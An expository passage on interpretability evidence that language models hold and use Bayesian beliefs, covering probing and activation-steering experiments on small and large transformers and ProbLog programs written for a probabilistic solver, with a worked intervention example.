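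A probe can show that a model's activations encode a belief, but not that the model uses it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal representation of its beliefs changed its recommendation. In the upper layers, changing the representation no longer had this effect, even though probes could still read the belief there. To test whether the model uses a belief, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

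*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) reports the most complete experiment of this kind, on networks with only 4,051 parameters. The networks learned to predict shuffled groups of three symbols. Each group is generated from a cause with two possible values and two effects, each of which matches the cause with probability p. With p = 0.8, seeing one effect makes the matching value of the cause 80% probable. Two effects that agree raise this to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, and two that disagree leave it at 50%.

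The networks trained on three alphabets with different values of p. For one alphabet, the training data never included the cause after both effects had appeared, so the networks could get these cases right only by carrying over what they had learned from the other two. They mostly got them right, though their confidence was too low when both effects agreed.

Inside the networks, Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the activations that records whether the evidence favours one value of the cause, favours the other or is balanced. A later step then scales this up according to how many effects have appeared. They pushed the activations along that direction and watched two predictions at once, for the cause and for the effect that hadn't appeared yet. Bayes' rule ties these together. If the probability of one value of the cause is q, the probability of the matching effect is

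0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q)

so raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 should raise the other from 0.5 to 0.68. The two predictions moved together closely in this way. This is hard to explain unless the networks really use one internal belief about the cause to predict everything else.

The experiment doesn't show that the models know which way the causal arrows point. A chain that runs from one effect through the "cause" to the other would produce the same data, so training could not have taught them the difference. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge this. The internal claim holds here for reasoning about observations, but the experiment didn't test interventions.

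### From small networks to large ones

The small networks show that a transformer trained only to predict symbols can learn to do Bayesian inference and apply it to cases it never saw, so the argument that a next-token predictor can't reason in principle is wrong. They don't show that GPT-6 does this with a paragraph about a warning light. The small networks were trained on one kind of problem and had no text to repeat, while a large model was trained on a great deal of text about machines and medicine and may have several ways of reaching the same answer. Mohammadpour and Franke warn that their results don't transfer directly.

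The closest evidence on larger models comes from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models sequences of symbols from 40 processes with hidden states, similar to the second task of Agarwal and colleagues. The models had not been trained for this task. Probes recovered the exact Bayesian beliefs about the hidden state with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers altered the part of the activations that the probes had identified, the predictions stayed about as good as the untouched model's, whereas control alterations made them much worse. So ordinary language models seem to keep and use something like a Bayesian belief, at least about sequences of symbols, which are very different from word problems with colliders and technicians.

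Another obstacle, which may be more serious, is that a model can have more than one way to solve the same problem. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studied Gemma-4-26B, a model that handles images and text, on problems about abstract relations. Switching off three of its attention heads, small components that move information between parts of the input, reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. With the same heads switched off, the model still got 100% right when it could write out its reasoning, because it had a separate route that ran through the written words.

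If the same is true of causal questions, a mechanism that researchers find in quick answers may have little to do with how a reasoning model gets its best results. Much of the computation would then happen in the model's written reasoning, so checking that reasoning would also be a way to study the model's internals.

### What a correct program shows

When a model writes a program for a solver, the program is unusually good evidence that the model's written working produced the answer, because the solver computes the answer from the program alone. GPT-4 did far better on BLInD when it used ProbLog than when it calculated the answers itself, which showed that it could represent nearly all of the problems but do the arithmetic for few of them.

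The answer claim then holds for the model and the solver together. Filbry and colleagues mean this when they conclude that current models with appropriate tools could already make complex belief updates in scientific work. That is enough for most practical purposes, just as a statistician who uses software still reasons soundly about the problem. The internal claim gets much less support, because the solver does the explaining away, although the model must somehow track which variable depends on which to write the right lines.

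A sceptic can also say that writing the program is only translation. BLInD's sentences are very regular, and a model could turn each one into a line of code without grasping how they fit together. Interventions make a good test of this, because a line-by-line translation gets them wrong. For the technician who forces the light on, the correct program is

```
0.10::fault.
0.20::test.
light.
query(fault).
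```

A plain statement that the light is on replaces the four lines about when it comes on, even though the text still describes those conditions. The solver returns 0.1. A model that translates every sentence will keep those four lines, add the light as evidence and get 0.337.
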